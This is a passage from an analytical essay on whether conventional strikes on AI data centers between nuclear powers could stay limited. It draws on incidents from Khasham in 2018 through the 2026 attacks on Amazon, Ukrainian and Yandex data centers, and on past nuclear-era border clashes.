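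On 7 February 2018 about 500 fighters on the Syrian government's side gathered with tanks and artillery near a gas plant at Khasham, east of the Euphrates. A few dozen American special operations troops and their Syrian allies held the plant. American officials concluded that most of the attackers were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group, though other accounts put far fewer Russians in the force. The War Horse, an American news site that interviewed three soldiers who fought there, reports that officials in Washington spent the first 15 minutes of the attack trying to get their Russian counterparts to stop it, but the Russians denied that the force was theirs. By its account, American troops fired warning shots, the attackers kept advancing, and the battle lasted nearly four hours.

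Defense Secretary James Mattis later told the Senate that the Russian command in Syria had assured the Americans that "it was not their people", and that he had then ordered the force "annihilated" (Washington Free Beacon, *Mattis on Russian Mercenaries in Syria*, 2018). American aircraft destroyed much of it, and no Americans died. Estimates of the force's dead range from dozens to several hundred, including an unknown number of Russians.

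It is unclear who ordered the attack. In *A U.S. Battlefield Victory Against Russia's "Little Green Men"*, Lindberg suggests that Russia may have been testing American resolve, that Wagner may have exceeded its instructions, or that the operation may not have been mainly Wagner's. Mattis said he had no evidence that the Russian officers were lying. But The War Horse reports that the mercenaries had an anti-aircraft missile system that kept American aircraft away until Washington talked to the Russians, and then went silent. If that is right, Russian officers had some influence over a force they had just disowned.

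The denial let Mattis destroy the force without attacking the Russian army, and it spared Putin from avenging men he had never admitted sending. Lindberg found no significant public protest from Russia in the months that followed. The telephone channel did not stop the battle, and the Russians may have used it to lie, but it let them deny responsibility before the Americans decided how much force to use. It also seems to have cleared the airspace for American aircraft.

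The channel worked better in March, when another force that included Russian mercenaries crossed the Euphrates toward the same area. The top American general, Joseph Dunford, spoke to his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and the force pulled back. The call may not have been the only reason, since the Russians had also seen the result of the February battle. Force mattered in that battle too. Stein (2021), a history of the American war against the Islamic State, describes how American fighter pilots kept the Russian air force from intervening.

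### Two encounters over the Black Sea

On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British RC-135 surveillance plane in international airspace over the Black Sea. Ben Wallace, then Britain's defense secretary, told Parliament three weeks later that Russia had blamed a technical malfunction. He said he did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation. Britain paused the flights and then resumed them with fighter escorts.

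A year later the BBC reported a more alarming version from Western defense sources. They said the Russian pilot took an ambiguous message from a ground controller as permission to fire and shot at the plane, but the missile missed. A second missile fell from his wing, while the pilot of the other Russian fighter swore at him. The RC-135 intercepts communications, so British officials probably knew more than Wallace told Parliament. If so, they made a political choice to accept Russia's explanation of a malfunction, which gave both governments a reason not to respond with force. That explanation would have been much harder to accept if the missile had hit the plane, which can carry up to 30 people.

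On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighter jets harassed an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of them then struck the drone's propeller, and the Americans had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact, and the United States released video. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the harassment was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. The American and Russian defense ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The United States reportedly moved its drone flights farther from Crimea but did not retaliate militarily. The loss was easier to tolerate because nobody was on board.

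### Drones and jets in allied airspace

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Dutch and Polish fighters shot down a few of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Nine days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland before Italian jets escorted them away. Russia said that it had not aimed the drones at Poland and that the fighters had stayed over neutral waters.

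Poland and Estonia responded by invoking Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which any member can call for consultations if it feels threatened. This commits the allies to a meeting but not to any use of force. Invoking it lets a government show voters that it is acting and gives officials time to work out what happened. After the drones entered Poland, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its air defenses in the east.

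Time to investigate can prevent retaliation against the wrong country. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early news reports said it was Russian. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile.

Something similar nearly happened over Lithuania in November 2026, with much less at stake. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) describes a drone that entered from Belarus early on 11 November, briefly crossed into Poland and later left for Latvia. NATO pilots identified it near Kaunas but did not fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and one missile landed in the countryside. A Lithuanian military official thought the drone might have gone off course during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia, in which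 case the pilots were shooting at a friendly country's drone.

The evening before a Ukrainian drone entered Lithuania, Russia's ally Belarus warned Lithuania's defense minister that drones might be approaching, according to Kashevarova (2026), in *Истребители НАТО не смогли сбить украинский дрон, залетевший на территорию Литвы*. The report is from Russian state media and cites the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT. Belarus gave Poland a similar warning in September 2025. Such warnings can be self-serving, but they make the receiving country less likely to mistake a stray drone for an attack.

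### The missiles in Poland

A Russian missile spent less than three minutes in Polish airspace in December 2023, and another went a kilometer or two inside in March 2024, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). On 30 July 2026, a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile carrying explosives flew about 100 kilometers into Poland and blew a crater ten meters wide in a field.

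On 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, three more objects came down in southeastern Poland, injuring nobody. Polish officials at first described two missiles and a jet-powered drone, but prosecutors later identified all three as Kh-101 missiles, according to *The First Test of Putin's Desire for Peace Is in Poland* (Croucher, 2026). The prosecutors traced the missiles to a factory near Moscow that had made them no earlier than October. Russia's ambassador denied that Russia was involved.

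Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident an intentional provocation. At the time, about 2,800 troops from 11 countries were training some 75 kilometers from one of the crash sites, preparing for a European force that would deploy to Ukraine after a ceasefire. Poland's defense minister said the timing was no coincidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026). Three missiles in one night are also harder to explain as accidents than one. But all three might have gone astray for the same reason, such as Ukrainian jamming, and Poland has published no evidence that anyone in Russia aimed them at its territory.

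Donald Trump's comments were milder. Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026) quotes him as saying that the drones and "little missiles" Putin had sent into Poland came down there "by mistake". Meduza treats this as a response to the missiles of 20 November, but Croucher and YAC News date the remark to the day before. Trump must therefore have meant earlier incidents, and had in effect accepted the accident explanation before the 20 November missiles arrived.

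Tusk had warned parliament in September that, according to Polish intelligence, Russia planned drone and missile strikes on Ukraine's supporters and would present them as accidents. Treating an incident as an accident helps contain it, but if Tusk is right, Russia can exploit that habit by attacking in ways its victims will prefer to excuse. Such attacks become safer for Russia as NATO accepts the excuse more reliably.

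Poland's response remained defensive. It asked for more NATO forces, and NATO agreed to send a surveillance aircraft. NATO publicly called the missiles landing in Poland a "grave violation" of airspace, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). A Swedish pilot on patrol that morning had permission to shoot at incoming missiles under certain conditions, but could not identify them in time because of bad weather. A few nights later, Poland cleared its forces to shoot down a Russian drone but held fire because the drone was turning back east, according to Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026).

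Poland also asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory. NATO resisted, as it had in 2024, when its secretary general warned that shooting them down could draw the alliance into the war. Consultation can therefore restrain the threatened ally as well as reassure it.

It can also expose disagreement. On 25 November, Trump and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said in a joint statement that it was important for Russia not to expand the war, even unintentionally. Trump then posted his own version, which added a warning to Ukraine (Meduza's *Trump unilaterally changes joint statement with NATO chief* (2026)).

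### Few attacks by one nuclear power on another

Almost none of these incidents was a deliberate attack by one nuclear-armed state on another's forces. Khasham comes closest, because American commanders knowingly killed Russians, but they did so to defend their own troops and only after Russia had disowned the attackers. If the BBC's sources are right, a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British plane, but his government had not decided to attack Britain. Russian pilots deliberately harassed the American drone, though they may not have meant to hit it.

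Unlike the United States and China, Turkey and Poland have no nuclear weapons of their own. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an armed attack on either as an attack on all the allies, but lets each ally decide what action to take. For a nuclear response, Turkey or Poland would depend on an American, British or French leader who would be risking his or her own country for theirs. The United States or China would not need an ally's permission to retaliate for an attack on one of its data centers, so Poland's restraint is weak evidence of how either would react. In the Turkish case, by contrast, the nuclear power was the victim. Russia tolerated the loss of a bomber and two men, but it could do without one bomber, and retaliating with force against Turkey would have risked war with NATO.

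### Robust restraint or avoidance

An optimist can point to the variety of these incidents. Over 11 years that included the largest war in Europe since 1945, aircraft collided, missiles landed on NATO territory and Americans killed Russian mercenaries. Mistakes by pilots and disobedience by hired soldiers did not lead to war, even when relations between the governments were terrible. This is good evidence that nuclear powers can tolerate accidents and small provocations, and that a single shot need not start an uncontrollable chain of retaliation.

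But the record is at least as consistent with both sides avoiding acts comparable to a strike on a data center. Much of the Western military aid for Ukraine passes through airfields and railways in southeastern Poland. Russia has had strong military reasons to bomb them and plenty of missiles that could reach them, but it has never openly done so. Polish investigators instead accuse Russia of sabotage and espionage in Poland. In the terms of Delaney's list, Russia appears willing to use deniable sabotage but not open missile strikes. Similarly, NATO governments have armed Ukraine, which has attacked Russian strategic bombers and data centers, but they have not bombed Russia themselves.

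The second reading is more persuasive because the most useful ways of containing these incidents depended on someone being able to say that no attack had taken place. Russia could disown mercenaries and blame a malfunction for a missile over the Black Sea. Stray missiles are believable in Poland because of the war in neighboring Ukraine. A government that fired a salvo of cruise missiles at a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could hardly claim that it had not attacked, at least in peacetime.

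A telephone line would still help after a strike on an AI facility, since the attacker could say that it planned no more attacks, though the victim would have little reason to believe it. The victim could also respond with economic penalties instead of force, as Putin did with Turkey. But Putin could lift his penalties after a letter of regret because he was no longer trying to get anything back. A country that had lost much of its AI compute would still want to replace it before its rival pulled ahead, even after receiving such a letter.

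## Attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine each attacked large commercial data centers in wartime, apparently the first attacks of this kind. None of these attacks was by one nuclear-armed state on another, but Ukraine did attack a nuclear-armed state, Russia. In October Ukrainian drones shut down two sites where Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, kept the supercomputers that train its AI models.

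### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 or 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Amazon told its customers that the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

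According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), the outages affected banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics. Six months later, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers were working again by then because they had backups or could copy their data to other regions. Amazon has promised to replace the damaged equipment.

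The strikes came amid claims that commercial cloud services were helping American forces choose targets. Buzatu cites a Washington Post report that American forces had used AI to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Under the laws of war, a data center is a legitimate target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker must do everything feasible to check this first, and must treat the site as civilian if there isn't enough information to decide. According to Buzatu, the public record does not establish that the Amazon sites were doing military work. Iran would have struggled to check, since cloud providers move work between buildings and outsiders cannot see where it goes.

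Any American response to these strikes is hard to identify because the United States was already bombing Iran heavily. The commercial effects are clearer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, insurance for data centers in the region has become more expensive, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles. Iran has explicitly threatened that campus. In October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

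If the review shrinks the project, Iran's threats may have limited AI compute in the Gulf more than its drone attacks did. Proponents of MAIM hope for roughly this effect. But the Emirates have no nuclear weapons to threaten Iran with in return, and the company that lost its data centers can build elsewhere.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, thought Russia was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*). As winter approached, officials in Kyiv feared for the networks behind banks, payment systems and public services (Sauer, 2026, *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine's digital economy*).

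The effects seem to have depended partly on whether a company had spare capacity elsewhere. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes attacks on two office buildings in Kyiv. On 25 September, the first attack damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. A day later, the second forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels. From 23 September to 8 October, Russia damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, and attacked some of them more than once.

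Russia's defense ministry said the sites served the Ukrainian army. After Russia attacked data centers belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, the ministry joked that it had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). On 6 October the ministry named four more data centers and called them "important strategic facilities of the armed forces of Ukraine", according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026), a report from Russian state media. The ministry released footage of the damage, but it does not establish what the computers inside were doing.

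Many observers instead see the strikes as part of a campaign against Ukraine's economy, in which Russia has also hit bridges, gas stations and shopping centers. Both accounts could be true, since soldiers and civilians often use the same networks.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones struck four Russian data centers within a week. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) covers the first three. *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (The Insider, 2026) covers the fourth, which Russia's largest bank was still building.

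| Site | Date | Reported damage | AI hardware at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | Fire; all operations stopped | Two supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Yandex, Kaluga region | 9 October | Part of the site disabled | None of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | All operations stopped | One supercomputer, Galushkin |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | Damage to an unfinished building | A supercomputer under construction |

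On the first day, Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). The outages affected Yandex's cloud storage and documents, as well as the websites of Russian Railways and several regional governments. Yandex moved work to its four other data centers, but Ukraine struck two of those within three days. Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. On 12 October, The Insider reported that replacing the damaged equipment could take months and that Yandex's cloud services were still in emergency mode.

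The condition of the AI hardware is less clear. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) notes that Yandex had not yet described the state of the machines at Sasovo. All three supercomputers were at sites that shut down completely, so Russia must have lost the use of them at least temporarily. Any loss could be lasting because they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace.

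Sberbank had planned to finish the Balakovo data center in early 2027 and put about 120,000 servers there. Russian authorities had said it would be the largest data center in Europe. The drone attack on the city also damaged homes and killed one person. Sberbank said all its services were working normally, but customers in Moscow, St. Petersburg and elsewhere reported problems with online banking and payments (Meduza, *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack*, 2026). The building was unfinished, so those problems may have had another cause.

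Ukraine presented the attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russia's strikes on similar targets. It did not comment at first, and for about a day it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the Sasovo data center, because the building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that also supports defense companies. The later attacks make it much more likely that the data center was the target.

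### Russia's reaction

In the following week, Russian leaders showed no sign of treating the attacks as crossing a new threshold. On 13 October Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the government was discussing them. In the public part of a cybersecurity meeting the next day, Putin asked for ways to improve digital security and spoke of "direct and hybrid aggression from abroad", but did not mention the attacks.

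On 15 October, Putin spoke about attacks on data centers for the first time, in a video appearance before a business association. He said that the Ukrainians were "squealing" about energy facilities and other sites, including data centers, and added, "They started it. They shouldn’t have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) treats this as a warning that Russia was retaliating for the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) says it is unclear whether he meant those attacks or Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

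The second reading seems more natural, since the Ukrainians would be complaining about damage to their own data centers. In that case, Putin was defending what Russia had already done. Either way, he said Russia had begun to respond and announced no new kind of response. His claim that Ukraine started it is also doubtful for data centers, because Russia had been hitting Ukrainian ones for at least two weeks before the first attack on Yandex.

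Neither account of the speech reports that Putin mentioned nuclear weapons. He had done so on 1 October, a week before the first Yandex strike, when he told a forum in Moscow that increasingly harsh retaliation "leads to a fatal point of no return" (The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026)). Marin's *Putin nu vrea încetarea loviturilor cu rază lungă în Ucraina* (2026) reports that he also rejected a mutual halt to long-range strikes, after again warning that Russia could use its "entire arsenal". These warnings cannot have been a reaction to the attacks on Yandex, and they failed if Putin meant them to discourage new kinds of Ukrainian attack.

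Russia could have cited its nuclear doctrine as grounds for a nuclear threat. The doctrine, as revised in November 2024, treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear power as a joint attack, and the United States had been sharing intelligence with Ukraine. American officials reportedly seemed more worried about attacks on oil refineries than about attacks on data centers. According to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026), the Financial Times reported that they had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking refineries.

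On 10 October, after the first attacks on Yandex, Russian forces hit a bank's facility in Kyiv and a data center in Odesa belonging to the internet provider Tenet. These strikes may have been Russia's military response, but its forces had been attacking such places for weeks and might have hit these two anyway.

### What the attacks add to the argument

These attacks bear on the fourth premise, that whatever kept past clashes limited would also limit a strike on AI compute. They make it harder to argue that data centers are too unusual a target for governments. Hendrycks and Khoja expected attitudes to shift until states could justify disrupting a rival's AI project. In 2026 governments justified attacks on data centers without mentioning an AI race. Russia said the sites served an army, and Ukraine said Russia had attacked data centers first.

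An optimist could point out that a nuclear-armed state lost the use of AI supercomputers on its own soil and made no evident nuclear threat in response. This is evidence against the view that any attack on AI hardware would immediately cause a nuclear crisis. The attacks killed few people, which probably helped. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, so Putin could talk about business losses and digital security rather than Russian deaths.

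But the attacks are discouraging for anyone planning a limited strike. Ukraine retaliated against the same kind of target within about two weeks, and Russia then kept attacking. Retaliating in kind is an obvious choice because almost every modern economy has large data centers, which are hard to hide or move. If China bombed an American data center, the United States could choose from many Chinese ones. Bombing one might look proportionate and so help contain the fighting, but China would then have to accept the loss without retaliating.

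One strike may also not be enough. Yandex moved work to its other sites after the first attack, and the disruption became much worse when Ukraine hit those too. An attacker trying to take away a rival's computing power might have to keep striking for as long as the rival had spare capacity. It then could not credibly promise after the first night that the attack was over, as India could on 7 May 2025.

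The attacks also harmed many people who had nothing to do with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites hosted everyday cloud services as well as AI systems. An attack aimed at a training run in such a building could also stop card payments across the country. The government would then have to answer to a public directly affected by the attack, and might reasonably see it as an attack on the economy. Striking a site that only trained AI models would cause less of this disruption.

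### Why Russia's restraint may not carry over

None of these attacks was by one nuclear power on another. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it hit American-owned buildings in two other non-nuclear countries. Russia attacked a non-nuclear neighbor. Ukraine attacked a nuclear power but has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that the drones were the start of a strike to disarm them. American leaders who detected Chinese missiles could not rule this out so confidently, as Delaney's doubts about China's long-range missiles suggest.

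Nuclear weapons on both sides might also make the victim more cautious. Russia did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Ukraine, whereas an American president would have to consider it from China. Russia's restraint in October 2026 had some other cause, so it cannot be used to judge how strong that caution would be.

Russia's mild response is easier to explain because it was already at war. By October 2026, it had been fighting in Ukraine for more than four and a half years. Ukraine had already attacked Russian refineries, warehouses and strategic bombers, so data centers only added to a long list of targets. Russia was also already using much of its conventional firepower, and had been hitting Kyiv almost around the clock in the weeks before the Yandex strikes. It may have responded so little because it had few unused options short of nuclear weapons, rather than because it found the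 loss tolerable. A strike on an American or Chinese data center in peacetime would be the first shot of a war, and the victim would still have nearly all its options.

Russia also lost very little ground in the global AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the race, and cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russian AI may trail American and Chinese AI by three to five years. Chervonenkis, Yandex's most powerful machine, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell out of the top hundred because sanctions made it hard to update. Amazon's sites in the Gulf mattered to banks and delivery companies, but they were not at the AI frontier either.

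A country at or near the front of the AI race would have far more to lose than Russia did. How much compute an attacker would have to destroy to slow such a country is a separate question.

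## Border targets and strategic targets in the homeland

Nuclear-armed states have mostly fought each other over things they could bear to lose. A *border target* is a post, patrol, camp or position in disputed or frontier territory. A *strategic homeland target* is a site in a state's undisputed territory on which its long-term military or economic power depends. In the five main clashes, the states hit many border targets and very few strategic homeland targets.

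| Clash | Location | Targets | Weapons | Duration | Deaths | Anything of strategic value hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–Soviet Union, 1969 | Ussuri islands; Xinjiang border | Border guards and patrols | Small arms, tanks, artillery, rockets | Two battles in March, clashes until August | Disputed; at least 31 Soviet and 38 Chinese | No |
| India–Pakistan, 1999 | Indian side of the Line of Control | Mountain posts, supply camps | Infantry weapons, artillery, bombs | About eight weeks | 471 Indian (official); over 700 Pakistani (disputed) | No |
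| India–Pakistan, 2019 | Balakot, in Pakistan proper; Indian-held Kashmir | Militant camp; six places in Kashmir | Guided bombs, air-to-air missiles | Two days | Few confirmed | No |
| China–India, 2020 | Galwan Valley | Soldiers near a disputed post | Clubs, iron rods, rocks | One night | At least 24 | No |
| India–Pakistan, 2025 | Much of Pakistan; northern and western India; Kashmir | Militant sites, radars, air bases | Missiles, drones, artillery | Four days | Fewer than 200 | Yes, air bases, but the damage was repairable |

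Clashes that killed more people were not consistently more dangerous. Kargil killed more than a thousand soldiers by Indian figures, but both air forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. The 2019 raids killed few people, yet within two days India and Pakistan were reportedly threatening each other with missiles. In 1969, China put its missiles on alert months after the heaviest fighting, because it feared a Soviet attack on its capital and nuclear sites. Governments seem to have been alarmed more by what the other side might strike next than by their losses so far. Kargil fits this less well, because American intelligence believed that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons during a fight over frontier posts.

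The table shows only that nuclear-armed states rarely attack strategic targets. They may think such attacks are too dangerous, or they may have had little reason to try. The table cannot show that these attacks lead to larger wars, because all five clashes stayed limited.

In May 2025, India struck Sargodha and Nur Khan, two air bases in Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan's air power depends on bases like these, yet no full-scale war followed. This rules out any simple law that a nuclear power will never tolerate an attack on an important site at home. But Pakistan did respond with its heaviest strikes of the conflict. It also kept the use of its bases, whereas an attack on AI compute would be meant to cause a lasting loss.

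### Why location might matter

Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can settle on using no poison gas more easily than on using some, and the same reasoning may explain why fighting stays at a frontier. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that unspoken limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, and that geography can supply such limits. In the Korean War, water surrounded most of the battlefield and a river marked its northern border. The strait between Taiwan and mainland China provided a similar limit, since "except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree". Sending no ground troops at all is another limit of this kind.

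Both sides may also accept the area of local fighting as a limit. When a state retaliates somewhere else, its enemy has to guess the new limits. Schelling thinks armies may respect a limit partly because they cannot be sure of finding another in time once they break it.

The events of May 2025 partly fit this argument. After India struck across the international border, its next limit, to attack only militants, lasted about a day. But neither army invaded and the navies did not fight, so two all-or-nothing limits of the kind he describes did hold. He does not say how often such limits hold, and admits that his analysis gives no strong sense of the probability.

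A national border is an especially conspicuous line. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that everyone expects a state to defend its homeland, but that it has to work to convince others it would fight abroad. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California, he reasons, Soviet leaders would have no reason to believe it would fight for Texas. By this logic, a government may feel it has to respond to an attack on its own soil even if what it lost was not worth a war.

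He also thought that the American homeland was more sharply separated from foreign wars than the Soviet one. Fighting in Central Europe or Iran could spread gradually into Soviet territory through hot pursuit or the bombing of supply lines, but it could not reach the railroad tracks behind the Baltimore docks that way. A missile strike on a data center in Virginia would be hard to mistake for spillover from a battle elsewhere.

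Frontier ground is also usually worth less than strategic targets in the homeland. Zhenbao is often under water, and before 1999 the Indian army abandoned its posts near Kargil every winter. Even so, the Soviets answered the ambush at Zhenbao with tanks and rockets, and India lost hundreds of men retaking its posts. But because the land was worth little, either government could have stopped fighting and left it to the other side without becoming much weaker.

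Finally, an attack on the homeland is harder to interpret while it is happening than a border clash. A commander at Galwan could see that the other side had clubs, but a government that detects missiles heading for its interior may have only minutes to judge where they will land, what warheads they carry and whether they are the first of many. If the missiles destroy a radar or a headquarters, the government has even less information to judge the next attack with.

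### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces, which are among the most strategic targets. In May 2024 its drones targeted two large radars that Russia uses to detect incoming American nuclear missiles, one at Armavir near the Black Sea and the other at Orsk near Kazakhstan. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, judged that the Armavir radar was severely damaged and that the attack on Orsk had apparently failed. The Armavir radar could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea, but it covered only a small part of the war zone. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in the war.

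Acton thought Russia was unlikely to retaliate with nuclear weapons for Ukraine's attacks on its early-warning radars, because that would be out of proportion. He also doubted that the attacks had weakened Russia's warning system much, since it has some redundancy. He worried more that Moscow might believe Washington had ordered the attacks and see them as an attempt to blind Russia before an American first strike. Russia could then raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, which would make a launch on a false warning more likely. American officials were concerned enough to complain to Kyiv, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

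On 1 June 2025 Ukraine went further and attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from cargo trucks parked nearby. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, published that week by the Washington think tank CSIS, found images suggesting that at least 11 bombers were damaged or destroyed. Russia had about 126 bombers and no longer makes the two most common types.

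Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy disrupts Russia's ability to respond with nuclear forces. CSIS concluded that the attack met this condition but found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, says the fact that the attack could happen at all matters more than how cheap or ingenious it was, because Moscow had long warned that such attacks might provoke a nuclear response. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concluded from the episode that analysts exaggerate the nuclear risk of conventional attacks, though he made an exception for attacks that threaten a large part of a state's arsenal.

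The bomber attack fell well short of that exception. By the CSIS count, Russia's aircraft carried 586 of its 2,832 strategic warheads, and most of the rest were on land-based missiles and submarines that Ukraine had not hit. Russia could lose a dozen bombers and still destroy any country that attacked it. So the attack is strong evidence that hitting a nuclear-related site does not automatically bring a nuclear response, but much weaker evidence about how a state would respond to a loss it thinks it cannot make up for.

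### Iran's missile attacks on Israel

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but specialists almost universally believe that it does. Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with drones and missiles. Israel responded by striking a military site near Isfahan. Dolzikova and Savill (2024) note that the strike was close to a nuclear research center but did not target Iran's nuclear facilities.

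On 1 October 2024 Iran fired a second, heavier salvo at Israel. The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel* says the main targets appeared to be the headquarters of the Mossad spy agency and two air bases, one of which, Nevatim, houses F-35 fighters. Satellite images showed more than 30 probable craters at Nevatim, but the attack damaged no aircraft or critical infrastructure. The United States urged a "targeted and proportional" response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*. On 26 October Israel bombed Iranian air defenses and missile factories. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Second Missile Attack on Israel* found that neither Iranian attack did significant damage, apparently because the missiles that got through were too inaccurate or their warheads too small.

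The most sensitive attack came in March 2026, in the fourth week of the war that Israel and the United States had begun against Iran. Hours after an air strike on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, Iranian missiles got past Israel's defenses and hit Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's main nuclear research center. CBS News reported that more than 100 people were injured. Nobody died, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attributed to luck. International inspectors detected no damage to the center, according to *Strikes Near Israel’s Nuclear Research Center Mark New Phase of War* (2026).

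A MercoPress commentary (2026) notes that Israel relied on missile defense rather than nuclear threats against these attacks. Because of those defenses and the poor accuracy of Iran's missiles, Israel never had to decide how to respond to the loss of an air base or a reactor. The attacks are therefore weaker evidence about strikes on strategic targets than Iran's choice of targets might suggest.

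### Why a nuclear-armed attacker might be different

Neither Russia nor Israel was in danger of destruction, and each could hit back hard with conventional weapons. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that nuclear threats are credible only when a state believes its survival is at stake, and that using nuclear weapons on a weaker country would have its own drawbacks. Weaker states understand this. Political scientist Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*, as summarized by the Notre Dame International Security Center, argues that the serious drawbacks and small benefits of nuclear use leave openings for states without nuclear weapons. His cases include Egypt, which considered Israel's nuclear arsenal but still went to war with it in 1973.

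If the attacker also has nuclear weapons, the victim has two fears that Russia did not have when Ukraine attacked Yandex. The fear of being disarmed makes the victim more likely to use nuclear weapons, while the fear of nuclear retaliation makes it less likely to, and history does not show which effect is stronger.

Russia's reactions to Ukrainian attacks hint that it cared less about being disarmed than about who was behind an attack. CSIS found that the Kremlin reacted mildly when Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable aircraft with its own drones, but more sharply when it suspected Western help. After the radar attacks, a deputy foreign minister warned that Russia's response could be "asymmetrical" and that the United States was underestimating it. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile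 at Ukraine. This was a stronger signal than its reaction to the attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft, even though the targets were less sensitive.

Another possible explanation is that Russia had more reason to threaten Western governments, which could restrain Ukraine by withholding missiles, than to threaten Ukraine, which was already fighting for its existence. Either way, these threats were only signals, and Russia never attacked a NATO country in response.

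### Conventional strikes between great powers

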